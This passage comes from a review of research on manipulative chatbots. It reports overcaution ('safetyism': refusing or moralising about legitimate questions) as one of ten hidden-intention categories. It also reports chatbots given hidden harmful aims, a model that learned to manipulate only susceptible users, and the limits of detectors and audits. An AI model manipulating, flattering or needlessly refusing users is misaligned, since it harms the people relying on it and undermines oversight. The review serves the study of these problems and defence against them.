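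The difference between the manipulative and helpful agents exaggerates how much harm the manipulative agents did relative to having no adviser, because the helpful agent's advice led many people to the best option. The decisions also had no real consequences for the people making them, who might have been more careful with their own money.

### Predicting who will change their mind

Software that detects manipulative language could also estimate its effects if such language reliably changed people's minds. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using conversations with 1,035 people. Participants asked a chatbot everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim in some conversations, a hidden beneficial aim in others, and no hidden aim in the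 rest. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine measures. Eight had no detectable relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

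Shen and colleagues then gave four language models each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in belief change (0.46² ≈ 0.21), and its predictions were off by 14 points on average. Adding information about the person's background and personality did not consistently improve the predictions.

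The models had an advantage over the detection methods because they were given the starting point, and someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points. The models also predicted the direction of a change, whereas the main test of the detection methods used only its size. Still, detecting a manipulative sentence is a different task from predicting its effect.

### Ten kinds of hidden intention

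Measuring effects on people takes participants, time and money, so monitoring millions of conversations requires software that examines the text. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tests how well such software works. It groups covert influence by chatbots into ten categories, which it calls hidden intentions, although these can emerge from training without anyone choosing them.

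| Category | Typical sign in a reply |
|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedging that avoids any definite claim |
| Authority bias | Unjustified claims of expertise, or fake citations |
| Safetyism | Refusing or moralising about legitimate questions |
| Simulated consensus | Claiming without evidence that most people agree |
| Unsafe coding | Convenient but insecure computer code |
| Commercial manipulation | Undisclosed promotion of a product |
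| Political manipulation | A slant towards one ideology under a neutral tone |
| Selective personalisation | Flattery, or echoing the user's beliefs |
| Emotional manipulation | Fear, guilt, urgency or false closeness |
| Disinformation and bias | Confident statements that are false or skewed |

In a small trial, all ten appeared in publicly available models, though not in every reply to the same prompt. For instance, when someone told Grok 3 that they were overweight and had ordered a family-size pizza, its reply mocked them for "drowning in grease and self-indulgence".

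The list is broader than most definitions of manipulation. Insecure code can be dangerous without affecting how anyone reasons, and a vague answer may be an honest response to uncertain evidence. A regulator would have to decide which categories matter before asking how common they are.

To test detection, the researchers had two small open models write 4,000 replies, half with a hidden intention and half without, so that they knew the correct label for each. People checked a sample of the labels. Simple classifiers tended to learn the topic of the training examples instead of the manipulation, and several failed almost completely when the same tactic appeared in a new context. Language models acting as judges did better, especially when the researchers told them which category to look for.

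An auditor usually doesn't know this in advance. When the researchers gave the judges only a general description of manipulation, GPT-5.4 missed 27% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. GPT-4.1, an older model, had missed fewer manipulative replies (20%) but wrongly flagged more clean ones (19%).

### Why most flags would be wrong

How useful a detector is depends on how common manipulation is. Srivastav and colleagues measure this with precision, the share of flagged replies that really are manipulative. If *T* is the share of manipulative replies that the detector flags, *F* the share of clean replies that it wrongly flags, and *π* the share of all replies that are manipulative, then:

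precision = (*T* × *π*) / (*T* × *π* + *F* × (1 − *π*))

GPT-5.4 catches 73% of manipulative replies, so *T* is 0.73, and *F* is 0.10. Suppose that one reply in 100 is manipulative:

(0.73 × 0.01) / (0.73 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.0073 / 0.1063 ≈ 0.07

If 1% of replies were manipulative, 10,000 replies would include 100 manipulative ones, and the detector would flag 73 of them. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 clean replies, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. In the researchers' test, where half the replies were manipulative, 88% of its flags would be correct. If only one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, less than 1% of its flags would be correct.

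Giving the judge more information does not necessarily solve this. The last column of the table applies the formula to GPT-5.4's average error rates, again assuming that one reply in 100 is manipulative.

| What the judge knows | Manipulative replies missed | Clean replies wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact category to look for | 18% | 11% | 7% |
| The definitions of all ten categories | 18% | 21% | 4% |
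| Only a general description | 27% | 10% | 7% |

With all ten definitions, GPT-5.4 caught more manipulation but also wrongly flagged twice as many clean replies. When it catches 73% of cases, half its flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.7% of clean replies.

The error rates are uncertain. Some answers marked wrong may have been correct, because a reply could contain a hidden intention other than the one in its label. But the test was easier than real monitoring, since the manipulation was obvious and fitted into a single reply. A slant spread over weeks of conversation would be harder to find.

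### What this means for enforcing a ban

If a regulator ran this detector on a chatbot that writes a million replies a day, 1% of them manipulative, it would get about 106,000 daily flags, of which roughly 99,000 would be wrong. No agency could read them all, and a company could fairly object to a penalty based on flags alone. Even a correct flag would show only that the chatbot had used a manipulative technique, while the EU's ban also requires an effect on behaviour and actual or likely significant harm.

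The detector could still help investigators choose what to read. They would expect to find one manipulative reply in a random sample of 100, but about seven in 100 flagged replies. People would then have to judge each case, which is also difficult.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI are hard to enforce with current methods. Their conclusion is convincing for slants that emerge from training, but less convincing for secret instructions, because an inspector can find those in the system prompt.

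Ordinary users are unlikely to detect manipulation themselves. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), moderators and users objected to the Zurich researchers' experiment with AI accounts on ChangeMyView after it had finished.

### Comparing many answers to the same question

Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors ask the same question many times and look for a pattern, rather than judge whether one reply is manipulative. Suppose auditors put the office worker's question to a chatbot 200 times, and 60% of the answers mention the reporting line in the first paragraph. When they repeat the test a month later, only 40% do. Any single answer from either month could come from an honest adviser. But a difference of 20 percentage points is about four times the typical random error for samples of this size, so it would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. With only 20 answers each month,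 the same difference could easily be due to chance.

Auditors can also compare the answers a chatbot gives to different users or about different subjects. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes a method for finding inconsistencies in how chatbots restrict answers about elections. The auditor changes one thing, such as a candidate's name, and keeps the rest of the prompt, the location, the browser and the settings the same. The same method could test for slant. If a chatbot describes one candidate's weaknesses more often than another's, the auditor can investigate whether the facts justify the difference.

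Comparing a long series of answers can reveal an omission that auditors could not see in any single answer, and it does not require a definition of manipulation that works for every sentence. But a difference between answers does not show which ones were slanted, and a change over time may only mean that the company has updated the model. Auditors therefore need a standard for a fair answer, or evidence of why the answers changed.

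Auditors also have to see what real users see. They often send questions through an API, which lets software use a model directly, but *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that results obtained this way may not hold for the ordinary chatbot. It cites evidence that the same prompt can produce different answers in a real user's account because the chatbot adapts to that user. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot learned to manipulate only the susceptible 2% of users. An audit with blank accounts would miss this, so auditors would have to invent convincing users with different histories and weaknesses, or get permission to study real accounts.

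### Naming tactics during a conversation

Detection and audits help regulators more than they help someone in the middle of a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a small tag under each suspect reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who click on a reply see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible hidden aim. A summary shows how often the chatbot has used such tactics.

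In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice on everyday subjects from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, it pushed people who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. People's agreement with the belief the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points on a 0–100 scale without the interface and by 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller increase.

The effect is large, but the percentage is less certain than the 12-point difference. The researchers chose topics on which each participant had given low ratings, so regression to the mean could explain part of the rise in both groups. Some people who had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them may also have been reluctant to admit it had changed their minds.

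The main limitation is that the interface only showed users which tactic the chatbot had planned before each reply, and did not detect tactics itself. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two researchers who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs. A dishonest operator has no reason to share its chatbot's plans, so for now the interface protects people only when the developer cooperates. If it relied on a detector with GPT-5.4's error rates, and one reply in 100 were manipulative, about 93 of every 100 replies it tagged as manipulative would be honest.

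The experiment did not measure the harm such mistakes would cause, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. People with the interface rated the advice as less accurate and helpful and were less willing to act on it, which was appropriate here. With an honest chatbot, the same reaction would make them less likely to follow good advice.

Many people who saw the warnings did not resist. About 40% of their messages simply continued the conversation, and they disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which makes people feel safe enough to stay with a chatbot they should leave.

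### Warnings before a conversation

A general warning about manipulation does not require a detector. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In one study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. In both studies, the model tried to change participants' opinions, and some participants read the warning first.

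Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, or about 2 points on a 0–100 scale. The percentage depends on how much opinions moved without a warning, and that movement partly reflects how people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. In the second study, some people also learned which side the model would take, but this did not clearly protect them better than the general warning.

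By contrast, warnings did not help in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments with slanted writing assistants. The task may explain the difference. Someone discussing housing policy with a chatbot can treat it as an opponent and look for gaps in its argument, whereas someone using a writing assistant is busy composing a text, and the suggestions become part of it. Testing the same warning on both tasks would show whether this explains the difference. For now, the evidence for warnings is stronger against open argument than against slanted suggestions.

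A warning can also do harm by making people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this with 2,144 Americans in *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities*. Briefly telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it roughly 23% to 28% less successful at correcting their misconceptions about economics. Those who were warned argued back more rather than withdrawing from the conversation.

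Orchinik and Rand's warning was less hostile and did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI. But someone can report the same trust in AI and still reject a particular piece of good advice. The researchers did not test the warning with a chatbot that was trying to help, so it is unknown how much the warning would reduce useful persuasion.

### Lessons and labels

A longer lesson might teach people to distinguish good influence from bad. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and choose the reply that will earn the most reward. The game also shows how models use emotional appeals and personal information to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then used a chatbot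 that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no good cause, or recommended a hotel.

The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half of the people who watched the video had been persuaded, about 37% of those who played the game would have been. The true reduction in odds could be anywhere from almost zero to about two-thirds.

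Fewer people gave in to the dubious request after playing the game, but fewer donated to the charity too. Among those who paid, players gave more than video watchers to the charity (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the dubious cause ($43 against $61). This may be a sign of better judgement, but each group was small, and the players who paid may have differed from the video watchers who paid. The experiment is stronger evidence that the lesson makes people harder to persuade than that it makes them more discerning. It also tested people straight after the lesson, so it does not show how long the protection lasts.

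Labels take less of people's time but have worked less well. Fan and colleagues cite research showing that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reliably reduce their influence. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's shopping experiment, labels on sponsored products did little to help people identify which products the chatbot was favouring. A label saying that a machine wrote an answer does not show what the answer leaves out, and if every answer carries the label, it cannot help people tell honest advice from slanted advice.

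### Showing people their profile

Other tools show users what a system has inferred about them. Chen and colleagues, whose probes read a chatbot's estimates of its user, designed a dashboard that displays these estimates and lets the user change them. Someone who was shown no direct flights to Hawaii could raise the estimate of their social class and see whether the answer improved. This could expose a slant that depends on who the user is, but not one that affects everybody equally. The dashboard also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders do not have for most commercial chatbots.

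There is only weak evidence that people become harder to influence when they see the profile a system has of them. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, learning about the sensing did not clearly reduce the chatbot's effect on people's opinions. Seeing a profile also can't help users who never look at it, and most of the users Pew surveyed had not known that Facebook kept lists of their interests.

Correcting a profile can also make manipulation more effective. If the office worker saw that the chatbot had overestimated how much they valued loyalty and changed the setting, an honest chatbot could give better advice, but a manipulative one would have more accurate information about what to appeal to. Letting people delete their profile or turn off personalisation avoids this problem, though they lose advice tailored to their circumstances.

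### When is a defence worth its cost?

The value of a general warning depends on how much of the advice people get is slanted. Suppose a user receives nine honest answers for every slanted one, and each influences them equally. A warning that halves the influence of every answer halves the harm from the slanted answer, but also the benefit of the nine honest ones. It is worthwhile only if a slanted answer does more than nine times as much harm as an honest one does good. This may be true of advice about large investments or a close election, but probably not of recipes.

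A defence that tells good advice from bad would avoid this trade-off. Such a defence can start before an answer reaches the user. Costello and colleagues, for example, found that instructing a model to be accurate weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories much more than its arguments against them. But the operator controls such instructions, so they offer little protection against an operator who wants to mislead.

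The office worker would probably not have any of these tools. They could ask the chatbot to make the case for reporting the colleague, as some participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment did when they asked for other perspectives. But participants who redirected the chatbot in ways like this were not reliably less influenced, and a chatbot instructed to discourage reports could make the case for reporting sound weak. Smith and colleagues suggest that the safest response is sometimes to use another system or a non-AI source. The worker could, for example, read the company's reporting policy or ask someone with no stake in the decision.
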